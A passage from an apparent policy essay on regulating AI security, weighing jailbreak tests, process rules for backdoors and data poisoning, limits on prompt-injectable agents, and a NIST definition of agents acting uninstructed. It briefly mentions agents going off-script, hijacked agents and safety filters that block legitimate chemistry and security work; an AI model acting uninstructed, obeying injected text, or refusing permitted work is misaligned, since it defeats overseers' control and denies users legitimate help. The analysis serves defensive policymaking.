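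How quickly a list of attacks becomes outdated, however, depends on what it lists. Individual prompts become obsolete quickly, since developers can block them as soon as they circulate. Techniques last longer, which is why FAR.AI could adapt published ideas and still break two leading models. Broad classes such as prompt injection last longest, because they follow from the way the models work. A law could safely name the classes and leave a specialist body to update the list of techniques.

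Age also affects passes and failures differently. Passing a 2026 test in 2029 shows little, because attackers will have had three more years to develop ideas, but failing it still reveals a serious weakness that attackers have known about for years. An old list can therefore still identify models that are too weak, even when it can no longer identify strong ones. FAR.AI presents its standard this way, as a minimum that guarantees nothing about the models that meet it.

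The process side's other objection is that developers will prepare for the test. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI even suggest that developers could generate millions of attacks from the toolkit and use the results to improve their safeguards. Doing so would be worthwhile because it would close off many attacks that criminals can easily find. But the developer's score would then overstate how well its model resists unlisted techniques, and the money spent on listed attacks might have been better spent elsewhere.

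Testers can measure this effect by keeping some techniques secret. If a model resists the published techniques but fails against the secret ones, the developer has probably prepared for the test without fixing the underlying problem. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions that FAR.AI held back some attacks, but it doesn't describe a plan to use them this way.

A minimum score can also encourage developers to block too much. The Minimal Standard counts only answers to harmful requests, so a developer could meet it with filters that block a great deal of legitimate chemistry and security work. Anthropic accepted that its new filter for Claude Fable 5 would block some legitimate work. A fairer standard would also limit wrongly refused requests.

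### Which approach suits which attack class

The case for regulating process is strongest where no valid test exists. A regulator can't set a pass mark for hidden backdoors, but it can require developers to record where their training data came from, and an auditor can check those records. For data poisoning, process rules may be the only enforceable ones.

Jailbreaks are different because a test for them can be both easy to run and informative. FAR.AI tested four companies' flagship models in two separate weeks of work, using ordinary accounts, and the results differed enormously. It is hard to justify a framework that lets a developer fail such a test without consequence. The arguments about ageing lists and preparation are good reasons to keep the test up to date and to avoid treating a pass as proof of safety, but they give a regulator little reason to ignore a failure.

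Prompt injection falls between the two. Testers can measure it, but a good score doesn't make an agent safe, so a useful rule would regulate what the agent can reach. Meta's Rule of Two is an example, and an auditor can check compliance by examining the agent's permissions. Such a rule sets a minimum outcome that the whole system's design must meet, whatever the model's score.

A single law could require models to pass a regularly updated jailbreak test, limit agents that read untrusted text, and make developers keep records of training data. It could use yearly audits, which Illinois has already created, to check all three. To add the rest, the Illinois legislature would need to give a body the authority to maintain the jailbreak test, and developers whose models were about to fail would put pressure on that body.

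### Limits of the seven questions

The seven questions test whether a text contains answers, not whether those answers are good. For example, a standard might require ten random attacks on every new model and fail the model if any of them works. That standard is clear about effort and what counts as failing. But if all ten attacks fail, up to 26% of such attacks could still succeed, by the arithmetic for null results. A framework that answers every question clearly could therefore be worse than a vague one that a conscientious developer applies well.

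*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes judging quality directly. Graders would give a company's safety framework a grade from A (the gold standard) to F on each of seven criteria, which the rubric breaks down into 21 indicators. This can capture differences that checking only for answers would miss. But grading requires judgement, so two graders may disagree about the same framework, whereas they should nearly always agree on whether it names any attack classes. It makes sense to check that a framework has an answer before grading it.

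A clear answer can also mislead someone who reads only one document. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents get out of control during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" must involve actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. Actions that result from a prompt injection or a planted backdoor fall outside this definition because an adversary instructed them.

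The distinction is reasonable, because an agent that misbehaves on its own needs a different investigation from one that an outsider has hijacked. But a company that counted only control incidents would miss successful prompt injections, and its agents might seem safer than they were. It would need a separate procedure for attacks. Several of the practices would help in either case, such as giving agents only the permissions they need and restricting which network addresses they can contact.

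Judging a framework by the seven questions can be unfair if it deliberately leaves detail to other documents. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and lists attacks including data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. Neither article sets a pass mark. The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards and a code of practice, partly because specialists can revise those documents faster than legislators can amend a law.

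Someone who looked for answers to the seven questions only in the two articles would therefore underestimate what the EU requires. Where an article delegates the answer to another document, it is fairer to check that document too. In Illinois, that document is the developer's own framework. If the document is vague or hasn't been written yet, the question has no answer in practice, even though the law says who should provide one.
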